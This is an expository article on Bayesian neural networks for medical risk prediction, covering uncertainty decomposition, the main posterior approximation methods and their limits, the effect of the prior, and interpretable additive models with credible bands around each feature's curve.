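# Bayesian uncertainty in interpretable neural networks for medical prediction

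## What a Bayesian network tells a clinician about a patient

A Bayesian neural network is a neural network with a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that turn its inputs into an output. An ordinary network has one fixed value for each weight. Medical researchers use both kinds to estimate, from a patient's record, the risk that the patient has a disease or will die in hospital. The ordinary network gives one figure. The Bayesian one gives a range of plausible figures, and a clinician can look at the width of the range as well as its average. (Statisticians also use the phrase "Bayesian network" for a diagram of dependencies between variables, which is a different thing.)

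Some researchers build the same idea into interpretable networks, whose structure lets a person read off how each input affects the output. Fan (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues for combining explanation with uncertainty estimation, because methods for explaining a prediction usually leave out how reliable it is, and methods for estimating uncertainty leave out why the prediction is uncertain. Papers that combine them often report higher accuracy on medical datasets and also call the model better explained and more trustworthy. Whether the higher accuracy supports those claims depends on what the distribution over weights contributes.

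### From one set of weights to many

A network that predicts death in intensive care takes as its input $x$ the patient's record turned into numbers, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. Its output $f(x;\theta)$ is the estimated risk of death, between 0 and 1, where $\theta$ is the set of all its weights. Training an ordinary network means searching for the one $\theta$ that makes the known outcomes of past patients most probable. The trained network then gives each new patient a single risk estimate, such as 0.3.

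The trouble is that a few hundred patients, or even several thousand, rarely single out one $\theta$. Other weights may fit the past patients almost as well and give the next patient quite a different risk. The Bayesian approach keeps all the candidates and attaches a probability to each. Overweg, Popkes and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Outcome Prediction with Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks in Intensive Care*, do this for exactly the task above, starting from Bayes' rule:

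$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)}{p(D)}$$

The training data $D$ consist of the records $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of $N$ past patients, with an outcome $y_n$ for each, 1 for death and 0 for survival. The prior, $p(\theta)$, describes how probable the modeller considers each setting of the weights before seeing any data. The likelihood, $p(D \mid \theta)$, is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ assigns to the observed outcomes. It is the product of $f(x_n;\theta)$ for each patient who died and $1 - f(x_n;\theta)$ for each who survived. The denominator, $p(D)$, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, and serves only to make the probabilities add up to one. The left-hand side, $p(\theta \mid D)$, is the posterior, the distribution over the weights given the training data.

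Suppose, for example, that a network's weights have only two possible settings, which start out equally probable. The first setting gives a patient a 0.8 risk of death, and the second gives 0.4. If the patient dies, the posterior probabilities of the two settings become 2/3 and 1/3. If the settings then give the next patient risks of 0.3 and 0.6, the combined prediction is 2/3 × 0.3 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 0.4.

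A real network has thousands or millions of weights, each free to take any value, so the sum becomes an integral:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) = \int p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)\, d\theta$$

Here $x^*$ is the new patient's record and $y^*$ is the unknown outcome. The term $p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta)$ is the prediction of one particular network, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ determines how much that prediction counts. The integral gives the posterior predictive distribution. It cannot be computed exactly for a network of useful size, so software samples network weights from an approximate posterior and averages the resulting outputs.

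The average prediction can differ from that of the single best-fitting model. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (Riley, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who would choose a prostate biopsy if the risk of cancer were 0.05 or more. The fitted model, a logistic regression, is much simpler than a neural network and gives a risk of 0.051. Averaging over the plausible versions of the model gives 0.047, so the patient would not choose a biopsy. A shift this small changes the decision only for patients close to their threshold.

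Besides the average, the network gives a spread, which can be reported as a credible interval, a range that contains the patient's risk with a stated posterior probability, given the model and the prior. Readers easily confuse this with the interval around a model's performance, which is common in the same papers. Riley and colleagues report a risk of a bad outcome of 0.59 for a hypothetical 54-year-old with a head injury, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. This is a confidence interval, the non-Bayesian counterpart of a credible interval, and it concerns one patient. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) tested an ovarian cancer model called ADNEX on 894 women. It ranked a random woman with a malignant tumour above a random woman with a benign one 91% of the time, with a 95% interval from 89% to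 93%. This second interval describes how precisely the test set measured the model's performance, not any one woman's risk.

### Two patients with a risk of one half

A prediction can be spread out because of two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty would remain even if we knew the right model, because patients with the same recorded variables can have different outcomes. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right, and more data could reduce it.

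Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, separate the two with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For an event with probability $p$ the entropy in bits is

$$h(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 0 when the event is certain either way and reaches its maximum of 1 at $p = 0.5$. The decomposition is

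$$H[y^* \mid x^*, D] = \mathbb{E}_{p(\theta \mid D)}\big[H[y^* \mid x^*, \theta]\big] + I(y^*; \theta \mid x^*, D).$$

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the averaged prediction. The first term on the right is the aleatoric part, the entropy of each network's own prediction, averaged over the posterior. The last term is the epistemic part, the mutual information between the outcome and the weights. It measures how much the uncertainty about the outcome would fall, on average, if we learned the right weights. In practice, we compute it by subtracting the aleatoric part from the total.

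Consider two patients, both with an average risk of 0.5.

| | Risks from the sampled networks | Average risk | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | all 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Patient B | half 0.1, half 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.469 bits | 0.531 bits |

For Patient A, every network's prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, so the average entropy is 1 bit and the epistemic term is zero. For Patient B, each network's prediction is fairly definite. Both $h(0.1)$ and $h(0.9)$ are 0.469 bits, so the average is also 0.469 bits, and the remaining 0.531 bits come from the networks' disagreement. The split depends on the measure used. Depeweg and colleagues also give a version based on variance, which divides Patient B's total of 0.25 into 0.09 aleatoric and 0.16 epistemic, making the epistemic share 64%, compared with 53% with entropy.

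If the only choice is to treat now or not to treat, the decision is the same for both patients. With fixed harms and benefits, the expected value of treating depends only on the average risk, which is 0.5 for both. The difference between the patients matters when the clinician has other options. For Patient A, a better-trained version of the same model would probably still give 0.5, and only a new measurement of something missing from the record could sharpen the prediction. For Patient B, the available data support two incompatible accounts, and a clinician who knew this might want a second opinion before acting on an average that none of the networks predicted.

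Such differences occur in real hospital data. In *Analyzing the Role of Model Uncertainty for Electronic Health Records*, Dusenberry, Tran and colleagues (2019) trained 200 networks, differing only in their random seed, to predict death among intensive care patients, and treated the collection as a stand-in for a posterior. The networks performed almost equally well on the test set, with a mean AUROC (the probability of ranking a random patient who died above a random one who survived) of 0.862 and a standard deviation of 0.003. Yet for some patients the highest and lowest predicted risks were as much as 57.5 percentage points apart. This range is a harsh measure, since adding networks can only widen it. But the disagreement, which the averaged risk alone hides, also affected decisions. When Dusenberry and colleagues set each network's threshold to catch 70% of deaths, the networks agreed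 on what to predict for one patient and split over another.

### What the epistemic term leaves out

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty, as measured by the mutual-information term, can stay the same however much data of the same kind one collects. In a rough medical version of the paper's construction, all the training patients are adults, and one unknown fact determines the outcome in children but has no effect on the data from adults. The model then has one bit of epistemic uncertainty about a child's outcome. Data from a million more adults would not reduce it, but observing a single child's outcome would remove it. A large epistemic term is therefore a reason to ask where new data should come from, since a bigger sample from the same hospital may not reduce it.

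A more practical limit is that a posterior over weights is conditional on everything the modeller decided beforehand. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) measured how much such decisions can change risk estimates. They trained 59,400 models to estimate the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, varying the training sample, model type, measurement definitions and the hospital that supplied the data, and applied them all to the same 100 patients. The table gives the width of the range that held the middle 95% of a patient's risk estimates, averaged over patients.

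| Patients in each training set | Only the training sample varies | Everything varies |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The models were regressions and tree-based methods, and the large training sets were synthetic, so the numbers do not carry over directly to neural networks. A flexible network's posterior may also capture some of what Barreñada and colleagues count as choice of model, because its weights can produce many differently shaped curves. It cannot capture the uncertainty that comes from how tumour size is defined or which hospital the data come from. With 10,000 training patients, a narrow credible interval could therefore be correct given the model and data but still leave out most of the uncertainty about a patient's risk.

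### Accuracy, calibration, uncertainty, explanation and trust

Claims about medical networks tend to slide between five properties, and evidence for one often passes as evidence for another.

Accuracy is how often the model classifies patients correctly, though medical papers often report ranking measures such as AUROC instead. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should have the event. A model can rank patients well but be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery. A model can also match the observed frequency without distinguishing between patients. About 49% of the women in their dataset had a malignant tumour, so a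 model that gave every woman a risk of 0.49 would do this.

Uncertainty, as defined earlier, describes a single prediction, whereas calibration is measured over a group of predictions. Dusenberry and colleagues' networks had an average calibration error below two percentage points, but their predictions for particular patients still differed widely from one network to another.

An explanation is an account of why the model gave this output for this input, and it should be faithful, meaning that it describes what the model actually computes. The same 200 networks offer no explanation, but they rank patients well, their probabilities are close to the observed frequencies, and the spread of their outputs gives an uncertainty for each patient. A doctor cannot tell from those numbers whether a laboratory result, a medication or a word in the clinical notes led to a particular risk of 0.6. A bedside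 score that adds two points for age over 65 is completely open to inspection, but it may be badly wrong.

Psychologists treat trust as an attitude of the user, usually measured by a rating, and distinguish it from reliance, which is what the user does with the advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review experiments on the subject and argue that trust ratings do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately, following it when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

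In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) gave 59 nurses and 9 physicians written cases with AI recommendations, slightly more than half of which were wrong by design. Participants trusted the wrong recommendations less, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, but still accepted 374 of 748 of them. Because this was an online panel reading invented cases, the 50% acceptance rate is not an estimate of what happens in practice, but it shows that lower trust often did not lead these participants to reject a wrong recommendation.

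*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper, Lodde and colleagues, 2025) found the opposite problem among 223 dermatologists who classified images of skin lesions. When their first judgement was wrong and the AI's advice was right, they switched in only 10% of cases. More trust might have helped these dermatologists, but it would probably have made the nurses' decisions worse. Reporting higher trust in a model therefore does not show that anyone benefits.

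Accuracy gains need similar handling, because averaging over many networks often improves predictions slightly. The average of Dusenberry and colleagues' 200 networks reached an AUROC of 0.864, against 0.862 for a typical member. A hospital could keep that gain and still show clinicians only one number per patient. Anything more the posterior adds depends on whether the spread of the networks' outputs picks out predictions that are wrong, helps to explain them, and leads clinicians who see it to better decisions.

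## How the posterior is approximated

The spread of a Bayesian network's outputs depends on which weights the software samples, but the software cannot sample directly from the exact posterior. The obstacle is the denominator of Bayes' rule, $p(D)$, which requires adding up likelihood times prior over every possible setting of the weights. With only ten candidate values per weight, even a small network of 50 weights would need $10^{50}$ evaluations.

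For a few simple models, such as linear regression with Gaussian noise, the posterior has an exact formula. A neural network's posterior does not. *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2025) attributes this to the posterior's very high dimension, its irregular shape and the dependence between weights. The posterior also has many separate peaks. Some differ only trivially, because swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the weights but not the predictions. Others correspond to networks that explain the same patient data in different ways.

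Practical methods therefore average over $S$ networks drawn from a substitute distribution $q(\theta)$:

$$p(y^* \mid x^*, D) \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y^* \mid x^*, \theta_s), \qquad \theta_s \sim q(\theta)$$

### Mean-field variational inference

Variational inference turns the problem into a search. The modeller picks a family of simple distributions, and training looks for the member closest to the posterior. In the mean-field version every weight has its own Gaussian, independent of all the others:

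$$q_\phi(\theta) = \prod_j \mathcal{N}(\theta_j; \mu_j, \sigma_j^2)$$

Training adjusts the means and standard deviations, together called $\phi$, to maximise the evidence lower bound:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{q_\phi(\theta)}\big[\log p(D \mid \theta)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big[q_\phi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta)\big]$$

The first term is larger when the weights fit the data from past patients better. The second penalises moving away from the prior, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which describes how far one distribution is from another. The sum $\mathcal{L}$ is called the evidence lower bound because of the identity $\log p(D) = \mathcal{L}(\phi) + \mathrm{KL}[q_\phi(\theta)\,\|\,p(\theta \mid D)]$. A divergence is never negative, so $\mathcal{L}$ can never exceed $\log p(D)$, the log of the evidence. Since $\log p(D)$ does not depend on $\phi$, raising $\mathcal{L}$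 lowers the divergence between $q_\phi$ and the posterior, without anyone having to compute the posterior or the evidence.

The standard algorithm is Bayes by Backprop, which Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*. At each step the software draws a random number $\epsilon_j$ from a standard Gaussian for each weight and sets $\theta_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j \epsilon_j$. This method, called reparameterised sampling, confines the randomness to $\epsilon_j$, so the software can differentiate the result with respect to $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ and improve both by gradient steps. Overweg and colleagues train their intensive care network this way on random batches of $M$ patients, multiplying each batch's log-likelihood by $N/M$ to estimate the log-likelihood of the whole dataset. Training produces a mean and a standard deviation for every weight,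 which doubles the number of parameters and, according to *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), adds significant computation to both training and prediction.

The weak point is independence. Textbooks warn that mean-field inference underestimates uncertainty, but Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026), in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, show that this is true of the weights and often false of the predictions. A small linear model makes the point. Suppose two blood measurements, in standard units, have been equal in every past patient. The data then determine the sum of their two coefficients fairly well and leave the difference completely open. With a prior variance of 1 for each coefficient and a modest amount of data (squared measurements summing to four times the noise variance), the variances are:

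| | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Each coefficient | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Prediction for a patient with both measurements one unit high | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Prediction for a patient with one measurement a unit high and the other a unit low | 2.00 | 0.40 |

The exact posterior gives nine times as much uncertainty for the unusual patient as for the typical one. Mean-field inference gives both patients the same variance, which is too high for the typical patient and far too low for the unusual one, so a clinician would get no warning that a patient is unusual.

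Odgers and colleagues prove that in linear regression with the usual equal-variance Gaussian prior, the mean-field approximation always overestimates the average predictive variance for patients like those in the training set. The excess can be extreme. With 1,024 weights and data varying along a single direction, the mean-field predictions were almost as spread out as the prior's. The proof does not cover neural networks, but in a small demonstration in the same paper, widening a network from 16 to 512 units per layer made its credible intervals much wider in the region where the data lay.

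### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a guard against overfitting: during training, the software switches off a random selection of units at each step. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed leaving it on afterwards. To predict for a patient, the software runs the record through the trained network $T$ times, switching off a new random selection each time, and computes

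$$\bar f = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x^*; \hat\theta_t), \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(f(x^*; \hat\theta_t) - \bar f\big)^2,$$

where $\hat\theta_t$ is the trained set of weights with those of the dropped units set to zero. The average is the predicted risk and $s$ is the uncertainty estimate. (When the outcome is a continuous quantity, they add a noise variance to $s^2$.) They justified this by showing that ordinary dropout training, with a penalty on large weights, approximately minimises the divergence between this random-deletion distribution and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a Bayesian model that puts probabilities directly on functions.

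Monte Carlo dropout can estimate uncertainty from a network already trained with dropout, without retraining it. The only extra computation is the $T$ forward passes, which can run in parallel on suitable hardware. *Uncertainty-aware deep learning in healthcare* (Loftus, Shickel and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 30 healthcare studies and found that this was the predominant method.

The modeller usually sets the dropout rate by hand, which is a problem because the rate affects the estimated uncertainty whatever the data. At a rate of zero, all $T$ passes agree and the uncertainty is zero, and it grows as the rate rises. Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked this out for a one-layer network that only estimates an average. The spread depends on the rate, the number of units and the size of the average, but not on the number of observations. With 100 units, the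 standard deviation is about 10% of the prediction at a rate of one half and about 3% at a rate of one tenth, and would be the same for 20 patients as for 20,000.

*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) proves more generally that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. Under Bayes' rule, a second identical batch of patients would square the likelihood and narrow the posterior. The paper calls this case somewhat contrived, and real new patients differ from the old ones, so the weights and the spread will shift, but nothing in the algorithm makes the spread shrink as patients are added. Learning the dropout rate from the data helps, and *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) gives this as the condition for dropout uncertainties to converge. With an ordinary dropout network, that paper's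 estimates of mutual information (the epistemic term) fell within a narrow range.

*Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) tests dropout on curves fitted to 15, 50 or 150 points with a gap in the middle. A Gaussian process and a network whose posterior was properly sampled both grew more uncertain in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, while the dropout network's uncertainty band had nearly the same width everywhere. Pooling dropout networks from several random starts recovered much of the correct shape, but each network had to be trained separately. The experiment used only toy curves with one input, and the paper does not reject Monte Carlo dropout outright.

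In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* (2021), Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues, who work in medical imaging, go further and call MC dropout essentially non-Bayesian. With ten weights, dropout can produce only $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ different models, and in their example the true one was not among them. Those models could still have a sensible spread, so the more serious objection is to how dropout sets that spread. Each model is the same trained network with some weights set to zero, so the data determine that network but do not separately determine how far the models scatter around it.

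### The Laplace approximation

The Laplace approximation also starts from one trained network, but takes its spread from the data. Training finds $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$, the weights at a peak of the posterior. The software then measures how sharply the log posterior curves downwards there, and fits a Gaussian with the same curvature:

$$q(\theta) = \mathcal{N}\big(\theta_{\text{MAP}},\, H^{-1}\big), \qquad H = -\nabla^2_\theta \log p(\theta \mid D)\,\big|_{\theta = \theta_{\text{MAP}}}$$

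Suppose a model has a single weight, the log-odds of death, and a flat prior. If 3 of 10 patients died, the curvature is $10 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 2.1$, the standard deviation is $1/\sqrt{2.1} = 0.69$, and the 95% interval for the risk runs from 0.10 to 0.62. If 300 of 1,000 died, the curvature is 210 and the interval runs from 0.27 to 0.33. More patients increase the curvature and so reduce the spread, which a fixed dropout rate does not guarantee.

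For a network with $P$ weights, $H$ has $P^2$ entries, so 10,000 weights would need 100 million. Software therefore keeps only the diagonal, which ignores dependence between weights just as mean-field inference does, or compresses the matrix layer by layer with a method called Kronecker factorisation. Many versions also replace the network near $\theta_{\text{MAP}}$ with a straight-line approximation, which gives the variance of the output (before its conversion to a probability) without any sampling:

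$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f(x^*)\big] \approx J(x^*)\, H^{-1} J(x^*)^\top$$

Here $J(x^*)$ lists how much the output changes with each weight. *Improving Neural Additive Models with Bayesian Principles* (Bouchiat, Immer and colleagues, 2024) uses this for networks that treat each input separately.

A Gaussian around one peak of the posterior does not represent the others, and it is symmetrical even where the posterior is lopsided. Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026) found in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* that the diagonal version of this approximation did well on log-likelihood, which scores the probability given to the correct answer, but considerably worse on calibration. They tuned every method for accuracy, which may have hurt the diagonal version's results.

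### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble is $M$ ordinary networks, trained separately from different random starting weights. The prediction is the average of their outputs, and the variation among the outputs indicates its uncertainty. Dusenberry and colleagues used such an ensemble of 200 networks for intensive care data. Training and prediction both take $M$ times as much computation as they do for one network.

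Researchers disagree about whether ensembles are Bayesian. *Bayesian posterior approximation with stochastic ensembles* (2022) repeats one argument in favour, that an ensemble is variational inference with a family of point masses. This argument is weak because a single trained network is also a point mass, so it would count as Bayesian too. A better argument is that separately trained networks can reach different peaks of the posterior, which a single Gaussian cannot cover.

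However, an ensemble does not weight its members by their posterior probability or represent the spread around each peak. For example, logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights has only one solution, so 50 such models trained on the same 100 patients would make identical predictions, and their ensemble would show no epistemic uncertainty. The predictions in an ensemble differ because the training problem has many solutions, and only indirectly because data are scarce.

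Repulsive ensembles try to close the gap by training the members together. One version moves each network by

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \eta\,\big[\nabla \log p(\theta_i \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(\theta_i)\big],$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho$ is an estimate of how crowded the members are around $\theta_i$. The first term pulls the network towards a peak and the second pushes it away from the others. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues on three sets of images, repulsive methods were consistently strong, while mean-field methods were the weakest even at their best settings.

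### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo is the closest thing to a reference answer. It treats the weights as the position of a particle on a landscape whose height is $U(\theta) = -\log p(D \mid \theta) - \log p(\theta)$, so that probable weights lie in the valleys. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Give the particle a random momentum $r$.
2. Simulate its movement for many small steps, using the gradient of $U$, to reach a new position $\theta'$ and momentum $r'$.
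3. Accept $\theta'$ with probability $\min\big(1, \exp[E(\theta, r) - E(\theta', r')]\big)$, where $E(\theta, r) = U(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|r\|^2$ is the total energy. Otherwise stay at $\theta$.

The unknown $p(D)$ would add the same constant to both energies, so it cancels. If the sampler runs for long enough, the positions it visits are samples from the exact posterior, though nobody can prove that a particular run was long enough.

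Hamiltonian Monte Carlo requires an enormous amount of computation for large networks. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) ran it on 512 specialised processors to classify small photographs. Each sample took 70,248 gradient calculations over the full training set, and the whole run took as much computation as more than 60 million passes through the data in ordinary training.

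| Method | Training | Prediction for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-field | one longer run, two numbers per weight | one pass per sampled network |
| Monte Carlo dropout | one ordinary run | $T$ passes |
| Laplace | one ordinary run, then the curvature | one pass and one gradient, if linearised |
| Deep ensemble | $M$ ordinary runs | $M$ passes |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | up to tens of thousands of passes through the data per sample | one pass per stored sample |

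Many medical networks are much smaller than those in the photograph experiment. Izmailov and colleagues also tested the method on networks with a single layer of 50 hidden units, using five small tabular datasets, one with only 308 rows. A single chain of 100 iterations matched or beat the less computationally demanding methods on nearly every measure. The computation required for the photograph experiment is therefore hard to use as a reason for avoiding the method when predicting heart disease from a few hundred records.

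### How close the cheap methods come

With the long run as a reference, Izmailov and colleagues could ask how closely the cheaper methods reproduced it on the photographs, which fall into ten classes. Agreement is the share of test images for which a method and the reference chose the same class. Total variation is the share of probability that they placed differently, on average. (For a yes-or-no outcome it would be the difference between the two predicted risks.)

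| Method | Accuracy | Agreement with reference | Total variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (one chain against two others) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.074 |
| Best cheaper sampling method | 89.6% | 92.7% | 0.099 |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 0.115 |
| Mean-field | 86.5% | 88.8% | 0.136 |
| Single ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 0.190 |

The ensemble, which many researchers regard as non-Bayesian, came closer to the posterior than the method with the Bayesian derivation, though none of the methods came very close. The ensemble and the mean-field network still had the best-calibrated predictions, so good calibration is poor evidence that a method has found the posterior. Finding the posterior also does not guarantee better predictions everywhere, since the reference did worse than the ensemble on corrupted images.

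These results are from 2021 and concern photographs. More recent work has mostly used other standards of comparison. The 2025 dropout experiment had a properly sampled network for comparison, but only on toy curves. Odgers and colleagues used linear models because the exact posterior of those models is available. Cheng and colleagues had no reference posterior and ranked seven methods by performance alone.

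They also varied the posterior's temperature $T$ (unrelated to the number of dropout passes), which changes the target to

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \big[p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\big]^{1/T}.$$

Bayes' rule corresponds to $T = 1$, and cooling, which lowers $T$, makes the distribution narrower than the rule implies. Cooling markedly improved mean-field methods but hardly changed ensembles with repulsion between weights. Izmailov and colleagues, using accurate sampling and no artificially altered training images, found that cooling was unnecessary for accuracy. This fits Odgers and colleagues' explanation that cooling partly removes the excess variance of mean-field methods on familiar cases. In their linear model, cooling also narrows the intervals for unfamiliar cases, which are already too narrow.

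### The prior when there are few patients

Most networks use a default prior, an independent Gaussian with mean zero and the same variance for every weight. A network with 30 inputs and 50 hidden units has 1,601 weights, but common medical benchmark datasets have far fewer records. Those that Bouchiat and colleagues use have 195, 270 and 569. The data therefore leave many directions in weight space undetermined, and in those directions the posterior is the same as this seemingly neutral prior.

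The effect on a credible interval can be large. Suppose a symptom is present in 8 of 300 patients, whose risk is about one half, and a single coefficient describes its effect on the log-odds. A Laplace calculation gives the factor by which the 95% interval stretches the odds in each direction:

| Prior standard deviation | 8 patients with the symptom | 800 patients with the symptom |
|---|---|---|
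| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.12 |
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 1.15 |

With 800 such patients the prior barely matters. With 8, a narrow prior makes an almost unknown effect look precisely measured.

A wide prior on the weights can favor extreme predictions, so it is not automatically the cautious choice. If 50 hidden units each output roughly plus or minus 1, and their output weights have a prior standard deviation of 1, the log-odds have a standard deviation of about 7. Before any data arrive, about half of the networks drawn from this prior give a patient a risk below 1% or above 99%. If the weights instead have a prior standard deviation of 0.1, 95% of the networks give a risk between 20% and 80%.

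Large experiments have found that the prior makes little difference. Izmailov and colleagues classified film reviews using three families of prior and got accuracies of 86.6%, 86.3% and 86.9%. Cheng and colleagues tried four families with the approximate methods and found almost no effect, but they warn against concluding that priors are unimportant. Both studies used far more data than a small clinical study has and compared accuracy and calibration over whole test sets, so neither shows that the prior has little effect on the interval for one patient with a rare symptom.

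Instead of a default, the prior can express a real belief. Overweg and colleagues use a "horseshoe" prior, which is sharply peaked at zero with long tails, and share its scale among all the weights leaving the same input. This expresses the belief that many clinical measurements are irrelevant and a few matter a lot. The prior's strength can also be learned from the data. Bouchiat and colleagues choose the strength that maximises a Laplace estimate of $p(D)$, the constant from Bayes' rule, which is higher for priors that make the observed outcomes more probable. With 195 records, the best strength is itself uncertain, and using a single value ignores that uncertainty.

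### What a medical paper means by "posterior"

In medical papers, "posterior" usually means the distribution produced by a particular algorithm. With dropout, it is the spread among copies of one network with different units randomly removed, at a chosen dropout rate. With an ensemble, it is the variation between training runs. Any such distribution can be used to report a 95% interval, but readers need to know the method, prior, temperature and number of samples to tell what the interval contains 95% of.

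In *Enhancing Diagnostic in 3D COVID-19 Pneumonia CT-scans through Explainable Uncertainty Bayesian Quantification*, Liscano Fierro and Hortúa (2025) acknowledge more openly than most that a mean-field Gaussian cannot adequately represent the true posterior, and they use a more flexible family that learns to reshape the Gaussian. They report that the resulting uncertainties are calibrated. This is useful to know about the predictions, but it does not show that the new family is close to the posterior, just as good calibration did not show this for the ensemble.

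For a small table of patient records, the researchers could check the approximation directly by running Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on the same network with the same prior and comparing the intervals patient by patient. This takes too much computation for a large imaging network, so the uncertainty estimate has to be judged by how it performs on patients whose outcomes are known.

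## Interpretable networks with uncertainty on each feature's effect

A single weight in an ordinary network has no clinical meaning, so neither does a distribution over it. For a clinician to learn more from the posterior than an interval around the final risk, the network needs parts that are meaningful on their own, such as a curve showing how the risk of death changes with temperature. Researchers have made Bayesian versions of several designs that have such parts.

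### One curve per feature

Logistic regression, the standard risk model in clinical research, adds up one term per feature to get the log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, of an outcome with probability $p$. Each term is a coefficient times the feature's value, so its graph is a straight line. A generalized additive model replaces the lines with curves:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + \dots + f_D(x_D)$$

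Here $\beta_0$ is an intercept, $x_d$ is the patient's value for feature $d$, and $f_d$ is the curve for that feature. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) traces the idea to 1986, when statisticians built the curves from splines, which are polynomial pieces joined smoothly. Later researchers used decision trees, and in 2021 Agarwal and colleagues introduced the neural additive model, in which each curve comes from its own small network that receives only one feature.

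The curves explain the model faithfully because they are the whole model. Adding the intercept to the heights of the curves at a patient's feature values gives exactly the model's log-odds. Only the curves' shapes matter, since raising one curve by 1 and lowering another by 1 leaves every prediction unchanged. Software therefore shifts each curve to average zero over the training patients. A height of 0.5 then means that the feature multiplies the patient's odds by about 1.65, compared with its average contribution.

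A plain neural additive model has no built-in measure of epistemic uncertainty, and noise in the data can distort the curves it learns. Bouchiat and colleagues showed this distortion on artificial data with known true curves, including one for a feature with no effect. The plain model learned a jumpy curve for that feature, while their Bayesian version learned a flat one.

### A band around each curve

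Their method applies the Laplace approximation, which takes its spread from the curvature around the trained weights, to each small network separately. The variance of the curve at the value $x_d$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}\big[f_d(x_d)\big] \approx J_d(x_d)\, \Sigma_d\, J_d(x_d)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_d = \Big[\sum_{n=1}^{N} \gamma_n\, J_d(x_{n,d})^\top J_d(x_{n,d}) + \lambda_d I\Big]^{-1}$$

$J_d$ lists how much the curve changes with each of its weights. The factor $\gamma_n = p_n(1-p_n)$ depends on the predicted risk $p_n$ of training patient $n$, and $\lambda_d$ is the inverse of the prior's variance. Each patient adds a term to the sum, so the curve's variance is small where many patients had similar values of the feature and large where few did. The credible band extends two standard deviations above and below the curve.

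The same calculation selects features. Training adjusts each $\lambda_d$ to maximise the Laplace estimate of $p(D)$, and at the maximum

$$\frac{1}{\lambda_d} = \frac{\|\theta_d\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_d}{P},$$

where $P$ is the number of weights in the small network. In words, the prior variance equals the average squared size of the weights under the posterior. If a feature doesn't help, its weights become small, which reduces the prior variance, which shrinks the weights further until the curve is flat.

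An additive model cannot represent an interaction, where the effect of one feature depends on another. To find candidate pairs, Bouchiat and colleagues fit another Laplace approximation after training. It covers a single output weight per feature and, unlike the earlier one, keeps the correlations between weights. They score each pair of features by $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, where $\rho$ is the posterior correlation between the two weights. They then add a joint network for each of the ten highest-scoring pairs, which takes both features as input, and continue training.

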